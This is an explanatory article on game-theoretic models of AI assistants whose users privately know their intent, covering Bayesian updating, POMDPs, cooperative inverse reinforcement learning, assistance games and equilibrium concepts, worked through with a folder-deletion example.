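# Game-theoretic models of assistive AI when only the user knows the intent

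## A user who knows the aim and an assistant that knows the system

An AI assistant is a program that acts on a user's behalf. It sorts mail, edits files, runs code or books travel, and it often does several of these things in a row without anyone watching each step. The user knows what the work is for, but the assistant often knows more about the system, such as which programs depend on a file, what a command will do, and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose a user tells an assistant to clear a folder. Only the user knows whether "clear" means deleting the files permanently or just moving them elsewhere, and perhaps only the assistant can see that no backup exists.

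Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, can describe such a situation exactly. The user and assistant gain from the same outcome, unlike the players in the best-known games, which are contests. The difficulty comes from what each of them does not know, and it also arises in practice. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy article from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns that agents working with less human oversight have more room to misread what their users intend.

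In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) model both the user and the assistant as decision-makers. A simpler model would treat only the assistant as a decision-maker and the user's reactions as part of its environment. They argue that this would miss how people adapt to their assistants. A user may correct an unwanted suggestion, or do something only to teach the assistant a preference, and such behaviour is hard to explain or predict with a model that gives the user no goals.

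### Players, policies and beliefs

*Game Theory Week 1*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, defines a game by its players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff function that assigns a number to how good the outcome of each combination of actions is for each player. For most purposes, an analyst can add a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiply them all by the same positive number, without changing the analysis.

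A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing a player may know or observe. Gori and colleagues call it the player's "rulebook". "Delete the folder" is an action, while "delete the folder if a backup exists, and otherwise ask" is a policy. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, the user's policy turns each thing the user may privately want into an action, and the assistant's policy turns each user action into a response. The whole rule matters because the assistant can't learn anything from a request without some idea of what a user with a different aim would have typed.

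Players often cannot be sure which outcome an action will bring, so they compare actions by expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability. Gori and colleagues give the example of an email client that cannot observe whether its user cares more about urgent work messages or social ones. To use invented numbers, suppose the client can move either kind to the top of the inbox, with a payoff of 10 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. If the client assigns probability 0.6 to work and 0.4 to social, putting work messages first has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and putting social messages first has an expected payoff of 4.

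Those two probabilities are the client's belief. The word implies nothing about a mind; a belief here is a list of numbers that add up to one. Bayes' rule says how to revise the list when new evidence arrives. Write θ (theta) for the user's intent, meaning what the user wants from the interaction. When the user takes some action, the rule is:

new belief in θ = (old belief in θ × probability that a user with intent θ acts this way) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all possible intents)

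Now the user opens a message from a friend. Suppose a user with work in mind would do that one time in ten, and a user looking for social news six times in ten. Multiplying each prior belief by the matching probability gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for work and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for social, which sum to 0.30. Dividing each product by that sum gives new beliefs of 0.2 for work and 0.8 for social. Sorting for social messages now has an expected payoff of 8 and sorting for work only 2, so the click has changed the client's best choice from work to social.

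Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use the rule in this form for conversational assistants, which revise their beliefs after each user action. They acknowledge that the rule depends on figures such as "one time in ten" and "six times in ten". These figures make up the user model, the assistant's assumption about how a user with a given intent behaves. If they are wrong, the assistant will reach a wrong belief even when its arithmetic is correct. Nobody can list every intent that an English sentence might express, so their assistant approximates by having a language model propose a few candidate intents and score how well each one fits the conversation so far.

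### Incomplete information and Harsanyi's lottery

In the email example, only the client lacked information. In the folder example, both players do, because the assistant does not know what the user wants and the user does not know what deletion would do. Private information is information that one player has and the other lacks. A game of incomplete information is one in which players do not fully know the rules, including the payoffs.

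In the standard treatment, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes incomplete information from *imperfect* information, where everybody knows the rules but some players have not seen every earlier move. Poker is a game of imperfect information because the players know what each hand is worth but not what the others hold.

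Harsanyi traces incomplete information to three sources. A player may not know what physical result the actions will produce, how much someone values that result, or which strategies someone has available. The folder example involves the first two, because the user is unsure whether the files can be recovered and the assistant is unsure whether the user wants them back. Harsanyi shows that all three sources reduce to ignorance about payoff functions, so one payoff table can represent both the user's uncertainty and the assistant's.

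In Harsanyi's view, an endless regress had held back the theory. The assistant's best action depends on what it believes about the user's intent. How the user should phrase the request depends on what the user thinks the assistant believes. How the assistant should interpret that phrasing depends on what it believes the user thinks it believes, and so on. Writing all this down would require probabilities over other probabilities, at every level of the regress.

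Harsanyi's solution is to imagine a lottery before play begins. Chance, which game theorists call "nature", draws a type for each player, meaning everything that player privately knows, whether about their own aims, the surroundings or the other player. Each player learns only their own type, but both know the odds. Both then know the rules of the game and lack only the full result of the draw, just as poker players know the rules but can't see each other's cards. This turns a game of incomplete information into one of complete but imperfect information, which the ordinary methods of game theory can analyze. It also ends the regress, because either player can work out from the shared odds what the other would believe after any draw.

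Harsanyi's paper gives the example of two firms that compete on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. Chance determines each firm's costs and finances, and how much each firm learns about its rival. Harsanyi also offers a second interpretation, in which each player is drawn at random from a large population of people of different types. This interpretation is close to literally true of a widely used software assistant, which serves a population of users. Some fraction of those who type "clear this folder" want the files deleted.

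The device requires both players to start from the same probabilities, an assumption known as the common prior. If the probability of "delete" is 0.7, the user knows that the assistant starts from 0.7, and the assistant knows that the user knows it. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) describes a standing disagreement over this assumption. Several founding results in economic theory rest on it, and it keeps calculations manageable, but critics find it implausible or doubt that it means anything as a description of what players believe. The critics seem right about users who are new to an assistant, since they have little idea what probabilities it assigns to anything. Harsanyi extended the theory to players whose probabilities do not fit a single lottery. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deal with a related problem in their experiments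 by giving the assistant a user model that differs from the simulated users it meets.

### Why a shared payoff does not settle everything

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff for any given outcome. Jackson and colleagues place it at the opposite end of the spectrum from the zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Most human dealings fall in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people whose phone call drops. Each would rather pay for a new call than not talk, but would prefer that the other call back and pay.

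A common payoff removes even that mild conflict. If answering a question takes ten seconds of the user's attention, the shared payoff falls, and the assistant loses exactly as much as the user does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract a penalty from the joint payoff when the user reads a question, writes an answer or receives the wrong action.

The players can still fail. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two people want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not, whichever restaurant it is. Neither gains from deceiving the other, but if they cannot talk beforehand and each tosses a coin, they will miss each other half the time. They need a convention. The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions, such as driving on the right, as arbitrary solutions to recurring problems of this kind, which last because nobody has a reason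 to depart from them while everyone else conforms.

Going to Luigi's is a *best response* to a partner who goes to Luigi's, because no other choice does better with that partner. A pair of policies that are best responses to each other is one kind of *equilibrium*. The dinner game has one equilibrium at each restaurant, and the payoffs don't favor either one.

Requests to an assistant can raise the same problem. A user could type "clear" for deletion and "tidy" for archiving, or the other way round, and either code would work as long as both players used it. If the user has one code in mind and the assistant applies the other, the assistant may delete files the user wanted to archive, even though both want the same result.

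With private information, the right action depends on facts that only one player has. Formal versions of the problem, known as assistance games, differ in who has those facts. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* models an informed user and an uninformed assistant. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) also assumes that only the user knows the payoff function, but it allows the assistant to have private information too, which the folder example requires.

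### Assertiveness

Assertiveness is how readily an assistant acts on its own reading of the user's intent without asking or waiting for confirmation. It is a feature of the assistant's policy. The crudest way to set it is with a threshold. After the click, the email client believes with probability 0.8 that its user wants social messages. A client that acts at 0.7 will re-sort the inbox, and one that acts only at 0.9 will ask first, although both have seen the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion from it. (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to stopping rules based on certainty alone, since these ignore what a question costs, how much the answer would improve the result, and whether the user could simply correct a mistake afterwards.)

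Assertiveness is easy to confuse with *autonomy*, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines as the extent to which designers mean an agent to operate without the user's involvement. Assertiveness concerns what the assistant does when the user's intent is in doubt. An agent may work alone all night and still stop at every ambiguous instruction. Autocorrect works while the user watches, but it is very assertive because it replaces words without asking.

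Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, add *proactivity*, which is deciding whether and when to act without a prompt. An assistant that notices a full disk and asks what to do about it is proactive without being assertive. They take their principles from Eric Horvitz, who proposed in 1999 that an interactive system should weigh the expected benefit of acting against the disruption to the user and the benefit of leaving the user in control. They compared five deployed coding agents using public documentation and reporting, and found none that documented a meaningful calculation of how disruptive an interruption would be. If the makers of these products tune assertiveness deliberately, they seem to use another method or not publish the one they use.

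*Accuracy* is how often the assistant interprets the user's intent correctly. Two assistants may both be right nine times in ten, yet one always acts on its interpretation while the other always checks first. Greater skill can justify more assertiveness, but it doesn't determine how much. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats autonomy similarly, using an assessment of what an agent can do to inform, but not settle, the decision about how much autonomy to allow. The folder example adds a difficulty, because an assistant can know the file system perfectly and still be guessing what the user wants.

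In research on language models, "assertiveness" usually means tone of voice. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the term to modal verbs, adverbs and other cues that signal confidence, and distinguishes such wording from the model's internal certainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a scale from 0.0 for hesitant language to 1.0 for language that leaves no room for doubt. Neither paper's usage covers readiness to act. An assistant that acts very assertively might still say timidly, "I'm not sure this is what you meant, but I've deleted the folder," and one that waits for permission might say firmly, "I will delete nothing until you confirm."

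### The folder in numbers

In the folder example, the user's intent is "delete" with probability 0.7 and "keep but put away" with probability 0.3. A backup exists with probability 0.5, regardless of the user's intent. Both players know these probabilities, which form the common prior. The user's type is the intent. The assistant's type is what it sees of the system state, the facts that determine what an action will do. In this example, it sees whether a backup exists. The assistant can delete the files or archive them, and both players receive the payoff shown in the table.

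| User's intent | Backup? | Probability | Payoff if the assistant deletes | Payoff if the assistant archives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Yes | 0.35 | 10 | 4 |
| Delete | No | 0.35 | 10 | 4 |
| Keep but put away | Yes | 0.15 | 4 | 10 |
| Keep but put away | No | 0.15 | −20 | 10 |

The right action has a payoff of 10. Archiving files that the user wanted deleted has a payoff of 4, because the clutter remains in another place. Deleting files that the user wanted to keep also has a payoff of 4 if a backup exists, because having to restore them reduces the payoff by 6. Without a backup, the files are lost and the payoff is −20.

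The user knows whether the game is in the top two rows of the table or the bottom two, and the assistant knows whether there is a backup. Together they could always identify the exact row. The backup affects the payoff only when the assistant deletes files that the user wanted to keep, so a user who wants the files deleted has no use for the assistant's private information. A user who wants to keep the files may need it badly, but cannot tell alone whether a mistaken deletion would reduce the payoff by 6 points or 30.

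## How the situation is written down as a game

The folder table covers a single choice by the assistant, but assistance usually takes several steps. The user types a request, the assistant acts, the user reacts, and an early step by either of them limits what is possible later. The usual model for someone who decides step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the world's possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a payoff for each step. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected total payoff. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

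The decision-maker in an MDP sees the whole state, but an assistant can't see its user's intent. A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. The decision-maker then needs the whole history, or a belief that summarizes it, because the latest observation is not enough to act on.

### The assistant as the only decision-maker

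*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats assistance as a POMDP in which the user's goal is the only thing the assistant can't see. This model, called a hidden-goal MDP, has nine components, ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩. S is the set of world states, and G is the set of possible goals, which correspond to the intents θ. A contains the user's actions and A′ the assistant's, which normally include doing nothing. T gives the transition probabilities, R gives the payoffs, and π is the user's policy. I_S and I_G give the probabilities of each starting state and goal.

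The game begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal. The user and assistant then take turns until they reach the goal or run out of time. The assistant sees the state and every action the user takes. In effect, it is in one of a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, but doesn't know which. Each user action is evidence about which MDP it is in.

Because π is in the list, the user's behaviour is fixed before the assistant's is chosen. The user may act poorly, but always chooses actions with the same probabilities in a given state with a given goal. The assistant can therefore treat the user's reaction to a suggestion as one more transition probability, like the chance that a disk fails. Fern and colleagues state that their model assumes a user "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant".

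In these models, the assistant usually chooses its action by a shortcut. For each possible goal, it calculates how good an action would be if it knew that the user had that goal, then averages the results, weighting each goal by how likely it believes that goal to be. This assumes that all doubt about the goal will vanish after one step, so the method ignores the value of any information an action would bring. When the assistant's belief is spread over many goals, the shortcut often favours doing nothing.

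One of their tests also concerned folders. A program suggested three folders whenever someone opened or saved a file, to save clicks. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 recorded requests in a hierarchy of 226 folders, using a simulated user who accepted any suggestion that shortened the route. The user needed an average of 1.37 clicks with an existing program, which made one prediction per request, and 1.23 with the hidden-goal assistant. (Earlier work had found an average of 2.6 with the Windows default.) The gain came partly from considering every folder as a possible destination and partly from revising the suggestions when the user ignored them, since that is also evidence about the goal. Because the simulated user behaved much as the model assumes users do, this test can't show how well the method works for people who behave differently.

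The other two tests had human participants, twelve graduate students in computer science. In a game about cooking, the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients without knowing which of eight dishes the user had in mind. With a version that waited until its belief strongly favoured a single dish, users took 54 per cent fewer actions than a perfect user would need alone. With a version that acted more readily, they took 64 per cent fewer. This is modest evidence for acting more readily, but the versions also differed in how they estimated the value of an action, and the experimenters had barred the assistant from pouring ingredients into the bowl because nobody could undo it.

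### The user as a second player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the user as a player rather than as part of the environment. The game, CIRL for short, is named after inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring which payoffs would make a person's observed actions sensible. The assistant in CIRL doesn't adopt the user's wants as its own. If it learns that the user wants coffee in the morning, it should help the user get coffee rather than drink coffee itself.

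The game is the tuple ⟨S, {Aᵁ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. S is again the set of world states, and Aᵁ and Aᴬ are the sets of actions available to the user and the assistant. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions. Θ is the set of possible intents. R(s, aᵁ, aᴬ; θ) is the payoff when the players take actions aᵁ and aᴬ in state s and the user's intent is θ. P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and intent, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later payoffs count compared with immediate ones.

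The game begins with a lottery like Harsanyi's, in which chance draws a starting state and an intent θ from P₀. Only the user sees θ. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the same payoff R, and chance draws the next state. The assistant's policy can use everything the assistant has seen so far, and the user's policy can use all of that plus θ.

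The new tuple no longer specifies the user's policy π, which now has to be solved for. Both players try to maximise the same R, so a user may accept a lower payoff now if the action gives the assistant information that will be useful later. The designer doesn't have to add explicit rewards for teaching or learning for this to happen.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the two-player game can be reduced to a POMDP. The proof uses a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the user a rule, such as "type this if you want the files deleted and that if you want to keep them". The coordinator is a single decision-maker for whom only θ is hidden, and the number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of intents. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which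 the assistant's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, while the user's action depends on those and on θ itself. The proof gives the best that two players could do if they agreed on everything before the user learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a real assistant and its user don't make such an agreement beforehand.

Later papers, such as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, often let the user move first. This suits software better, since an assistant normally reads a request before acting.

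### When neither player sees everything

CIRL handles hidden intent, but both players see the whole world state. In the folder example that would mean the user can see whether a backup exists, and half of the problem would disappear. The partially observable assistance game, which *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* defines formally and studies, adds two items to the tuple:

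⟨S, {Aᵁ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ωᵁ, Ωᴬ}, O, P₀, γ⟩

Ωᵁ and Ωᴬ are the sets of observations each player might receive. O gives the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and the actions that led to it. A player's policy now depends on that player's own observations and past actions, which may differ from the other player's. The folder example fits this form.

| Part of the game | In the folder example |
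|---|---|
| World states S | A backup exists or not; the folder is untouched, archived or deleted |
| Intents Θ | Delete; keep but put away |
| Starting probabilities P₀ | 0.7 for "delete" and 0.5 for a backup, independently |
| User's actions Aᵁ | Type "clear this folder"; wait |
| Assistant's actions Aᴬ | Wait; delete; archive |
| Transitions T | Deleting or archiving changes the folder; neither creates a backup |
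| User's observations Ωᵁ | What is in the folder |
| Assistant's observations Ωᴬ | The typed request, what is in the folder, and whether a backup exists |
| Payoff R | The numbers in the earlier payoff table, once the assistant deletes or archives |
| Discount γ | 1, because only one step carries a payoff |

The same paper gives an exact test for whether the assistant holds private information. It holds none if the user's observations always determine the assistant's. Here the user sees the same folder whether or not a backup exists, so the assistant holds private information.

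Both kinds of user type the same words, so the request leaves the assistant's belief in "delete" at 0.7. If the assistant sees a backup, deleting has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and archiving has 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8. If it sees no backup, the expected payoff of archiving is still 5.8, but that of deleting falls to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The assistant's best policy is to delete when there is a backup and archive when there isn't, for an average payoff of 7. An assistant that couldn't check for backups would do best by always archiving, for an average of 5.8. Knowing the intent as well as whether there is a backup would raise the average to 10. A rule that acts on "delete" whenever the belief passes some threshold would do the same thing with or without a backup, since the belief is 0.7 in both cases.

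Questions, warnings and requests for confirmation fit into the same tuple. Each is an action that affects what the other player observes. If the assistant can ask a question, the user's actions must include answering it.

Private observations on both sides make the game more realistic but far harder to solve. In CIRL, a coordinator could easily replace the two players because θ was the only private information. With private observations, the coordinator has to keep track of what each player might have seen at every step so far.

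### The names for these models

Researchers, including Gori and colleagues, classify these models by who makes the decisions, what each decision-maker can see and whether they all share a payoff.

| | One decision-maker | Several, with the same payoff | Several, with any payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the state | MDP | Multi-agent MDP | Markov game |
| Observations are incomplete | POMDP | Dec-POMDP | POSG |

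In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several decision-makers share one payoff but act on separate observations. A partially observable assistance game is a Dec-POMDP with two players, one of whom knows θ. In a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), the players' payoffs may differ. Every other model in the table is a special case of a POSG.

Gori and colleagues define assistance as behaviour meant to maximise the *user's* expected total payoff. This would fit a Dec-POMDP, but they choose the more general POSG because an assistant usually has no direct access to the user's payoff, and because a designer might want the assistant to give more weight to the long run than the user does.

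### Gori and colleagues' model of an interface

The tuples above have one world state and don't separate the interface from the assistant. Gori and colleagues split the state into three parts. The *task state* describes the passive part of the interface, which changes predictably when somebody acts on it. The *user state* describes the user, such as their goal, their skill level or how well they remember something. The *assistant state* holds the assistant's beliefs or other memory.

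A round has four turns. In the email example, the user first looks at the inbox, which updates the user state, and then opens a message, which changes the task state. The client then observes the click and revises its belief, and finally re-sorts the inbox, which changes the task state again. Each player has an observation function (what they see), an internal transition function (how their own state changes) and a policy (what they do). An external transition function describes how actions change the task state. Any of these can carry a payoff, so a modeller can assign a negative payoff to reading as well as to clicking. In a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), all players move at once. Gori and colleagues prove that their turn-based model is equivalent to a POSG by giving the idle player a move that does nothing.

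What a designer can do with the model depends on which policies are known at the start.

| | Assistant's policy known | Assistant's policy unknown |
|---|---|---|
| User's policy known | Simulate and evaluate a finished system | Design an assistant (MDP or POMDP) |
| User's policy unknown | Predict how users will behave (MDP or POMDP) | Let both learn together (Dec-POMDP or POSG) |

Simulating how people type with autocorrect on belongs in the bottom left, because the software is fixed and the typist's behaviour is the unknown.

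The main worked example is moving a mouse pointer to a target on a line. The task state consists of the targets and the pointer's position, and the user state is the target the user wants. The user can only press left or right, and presses the wrong way with probability ε. The assistant decides how far the pointer jumps. Each round adds a penalty of 1, so the best assistant is the one that needs the fewest presses. An assistant called BIGPoint keeps a probability for each target and places the pointer where the next press will reduce its uncertainty the most.

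Suppose there are four equally likely targets, two on each side of the pointer, and ε is 0.1. A press to the right raises the assistant's belief in each right-hand target from 0.25 to 0.45 and lowers its belief in each of the other two to 0.05. Jumping to a point between the two right-hand targets is now a good move, because the next press will help tell them apart. BIGPoint moves the pointer in this way to learn which target the user wants. Familiar pointing software fits the same description with other policies. A fixed pointer speed is a policy that uses no information, and the usual acceleration setting is a policy that uses only the user's movement. Gori and colleagues' second example also has the same parts. It is a language tutor that picks the next word to practise using estimates of what the learner remembers.

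For a new problem, they advise a modeller to work through eight steps:

1. Separate the task from the assistant.
2. Choose the variables that describe the task and each player's internal state.
3. List each player's actions.
4. Specify what each player can observe.
5. Specify how actions change the task.
6. Specify how observations change each player's internal state.
7. Write down any policy that the model won't be used to find.
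8. Set the payoffs for the user and the assistant.

The folder table covers most of these steps. It omits the sixth because, with a fixed intent and one application of Bayes' rule, there is little to specify. The third step is harder for a real assistant than for a pointer because the model doesn't allow either player's available actions to change. Gori and colleagues admit that this is awkward when a user learns new commands during use, and that the model suits well-defined tasks better than open-ended ones.

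Gori and colleagues also use the model to define words that designers often use loosely. A system is *adaptive* if its policy changes over time as a function of past interactions. Designers can measure how far the policy moves, how often it moves and how much history it takes into account. A system with a fixed policy is *reactive*, even if that policy responds to everything the user has done. A neural network that nobody updates after training is reactive in this sense, however closely its output follows the conversation. The classification also depends on what the modeller counts as part of the policy. The email client is reactive if its changing belief is treated as internal state, but adaptive if the belief is treated as part of the policy. Gori and colleagues don't present their definitions as final, and they accept that two researchers may model the same interaction differently.

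*Delegation* exists when both the user and the assistant can bring about the same change in the task. For each such change, the delegation fraction is:

times the assistant made the change ÷ times either player made it

The average of these fractions is the delegation score, which ranges from 0 for no delegation to 1 for full delegation. If filing emails is the only shared job, and the assistant files 90 while the user files 30, the score is 0.75. Gori and colleagues suggest the score as a measure of autonomy, which seems reasonable. It can't measure assertiveness, because the score would still be 0.75 if the assistant had asked permission for all 90.

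In *modulation*, the user's actions affect the task only through the assistant. Pointer software works this way, as does the folder example, where the user types and only the assistant acts on the files.

### Should the user be part of the environment?

Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment, which separates their model from the later ones. This makes assistance a problem for one decision-maker, so standard software for solving POMDPs, exactly or approximately, can be used. Gori and colleagues argue for two players, but they also treat the user as part of the environment in their pointer example. Their simulated user errs with probability ε whatever the assistant does, so the example belongs in the "design an assistant" cell of their table. They defend this by arguing that a designer should think about two players while building the model, and that the finished assistant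 can then solve a problem for one. The user's intent is still a hidden variable in that problem, whereas a model that left the user out altogether would treat the user's behaviour as noise.

Methods that learn by trial and error in an MDP generally assume that the same action in the same state always has the same chances of leading to each result. If users change their habits because of the assistant, those chances change too, even as the assistant is learning them. The assistant may also wrongly attribute results to its own actions, because a user who has learned to work around one of its bad habits can make that habit look harmless. Fern and colleagues partly deal with this by re-estimating the user's policy after each task. Their tests suggest that the assumption of a fixed policy fits some users but not others. In a game about collecting objects, some players took the same route whatever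 the assistant did, while others were more flexible.

Re-estimating the policy doesn't help with a user who acts in order to be understood. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with an example in which a user and an assistant build one of two shapes from blocks, and only the user knows which. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The user adds a block and then the assistant adds the last one. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block adds 1 to the shared payoff and each wrong block subtracts 1.

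Suppose the assistant starts with a belief of 0.8 in "tall" and models the user as someone working alone. Such a user would always put the next block at the side when building the wide shape, and would do so half the time when building the tall one, because either placement is equally good. After seeing a block at the side, the assistant's belief in "wide" is:

(0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

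The assistant still assigns a higher probability to "tall", so it puts its block on top and finishes the tall shape. If the user had started with a block on top, the assistant would have become certain of "tall" and finished it as well. A user who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this happens whenever the assistant's starting belief in "tall" is above 2/3, however rational it assumes the user to be.

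The proposed alternative is an assistant that models the user as a player who anticipates how an assistant will react. Someone who wants the tall shape should put a block on top, because that move is unambiguous and even an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes is less likely to make one when the evidence is clear. The assistant can then infer that a user who puts a block at the side must want the wide shape. One move reveals the user's intent whatever the assistant believed at first, and the user gives up nothing by making it.

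This reading is right only if users think that way. The same rules give the expected payoffs for all four combinations, again with a starting belief of 0.8 in "tall".

| | User acts as if alone | User acts to inform the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant models a user working alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Assistant models a user who is a player | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The more sophisticated assistant does worse than the simpler one with a user who isn't thinking about the assistant. Half of the users who want the tall shape put a block at the side without meaning anything by it, and the assistant takes this as a request for the wide one. So treating the user as a player isn't automatically safer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this kind of objection by arguing that their assistant gives the user more control. It responds more strongly to what the user does, so the user can get either shape by choosing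 the right block. In the table, a user who learns the code can raise the payoff from 1.2 to 2.0, while with the simpler assistant nothing the user learns will raise it above 1.6. This is a good argument for an assistant that someone uses every day, but it is weaker for one used only once.

Some models fall in between. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski model the user as a player with limited rationality who responds to the assistant as well as they can, given their beliefs. Their paper shows that the assistant's problem still reduces to a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, which is a POMDP for a single decision-maker who starts without knowing some of the model's probabilities and learns them along the way. *AssistanceZero* (2025) keeps the two-player game and trains a neural network to predict the user's actions, and the assistant uses these predictions for planning. The paper names accurate user modelling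 and planning under uncertainty as the two main obstacles to larger assistance games.

All of these models assume that users know what they want, but *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops that assumption. Its user repeatedly chooses among options and learns how good they are by trying them, while the assistant sees only the choices. Users who do better alone don't necessarily do better with the assistant's help, and a user can gain by making choices that let the assistant infer earlier payoffs.

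## Which equilibrium concept fits a game with shared payoffs

Treating the user as a player makes the value of each player's policy depend on the other's. Game theory has several tests for whether a pair of policies counts as a solution, and a pair can pass one and fail another even when both players receive the same payoff.

To see how, suppose the user in the folder example can't use words and can only swipe left or right on the folder, and neither direction has a built-in meaning. Everything else stays the same. The user wants deletion with probability 0.7, a backup exists with probability 0.5, and only the assistant can see whether it does.

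A user might swipe left for "delete" and right for "keep", or the other way round. If the assistant reads the swipes by the same code, it learns the intent, always takes the right action, and the payoff is 10. If it ignores the swipes, it does best, as before, by deleting when there is a backup (8.2) and archiving when there isn't (5.8), for an average of 7.0. If it reads each swipe the wrong way round, it archives files the user wanted deleted and deletes files the user wanted to keep:

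0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 20) = 2.8 − 2.4 = 0.4

Misreading the swipes is far worse than ignoring them. An assistant that is certain of the intent has no reason to consider the backup, so its mistakes include the worst one.

This is a signalling game, in which an informed sender chooses a signal and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an action. David Lewis used such games to explain how signals with no built-in meaning can acquire one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes assistance as a signalling game with the user as sender and the assistant as receiver. Assistance differs from other signalling games in that the receiver tries to maximise the sender's payoff.

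### Equilibrium with private information

In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each player's policy is a best response to the other's. This means that each type of player chooses an action with the highest expected payoff, given the other player's policy and the probabilities of the other player's types. In this game, this requires that neither a user who wants deletion nor a user who wants to keep the files could gain by swiping the other way. The assistant's actions must also be the best ones, given how often each kind of user makes each swipe.

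The game is small enough to check every pair of deterministic policies. The user has four policies, since each of two intents can go with either swipe. The assistant has sixteen, since it can delete or archive in each of four situations (left or right swipe, backup or no backup). Of the 64 possible pairs, six are Bayesian Nash equilibria. Two of these are the matching codes, which have a payoff of 10. The other four have a payoff of 7. In these, the user swipes the same way whatever their intent, and the assistant deletes only if it sees a backup. The assistant can't do better because the swipe carries no information, and the user wouldn't gain from the other swipe under either intent.

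In one of those four, everyone swipes left, and the assistant would respond to a right swipe by deleting the files if there is *no* backup and archiving them if there is one. No belief could justify this response, because deleting without a backup makes sense only if the assistant puts the probability that the user wants deletion at 5/6 or more, and archiving with a backup makes sense only if it puts that probability at 1/2 or less. The pair still passes the test, for two reasons. Nobody swipes right, so the assistant's response to a right swipe never affects its expected payoff. The response also gives no user a reason to swipe right, since a user who wants deletion would get 7 either way and one who wants to keep the files would get −5 on average.

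A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* excludes such cases by also specifying what the assistant believes in every situation, including those that never arise in equilibrium. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, write it as three rules: a message for each type of sender, an action for each message, and a belief for each message. The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and every action must be the best one given the belief at that point. The user can't see the backup, so the assistant's belief about the intent after a right swipe should be the same whether or not there is a backup. This rules out the peculiar pair and its mirror image, in which everyone swipes right. Four equilibria remain, two with a payoff of 10 and two with a payoff of 7. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is therefore useful for checking how an assistant would respond to inputs that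 users have never produced, but it doesn't give a designer a reason to prefer 10 to 7.

### The team optimum

In team theory, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied groups whose members share a goal but not their information. According to *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023), Marschak introduced the theory and Radner established its main early results. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics places it between the theory of individual decisions and the theory of games. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) sets out the formal version, in which chance draws a state of nature, as in Harsanyi's lottery, and each member observes part of it.

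A *team optimum* is the combination of policies with the highest expected payoff, which for two players is the optimal policy pair. A combination is *person-by-person optimal* if no player can raise the expected payoff by changing only their own policy. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) compares this weaker condition to a Nash equilibrium in which all players share one payoff. The swipe game's six Bayesian Nash equilibria are its person-by-person optimal pairs, but only the two codes are team optima.

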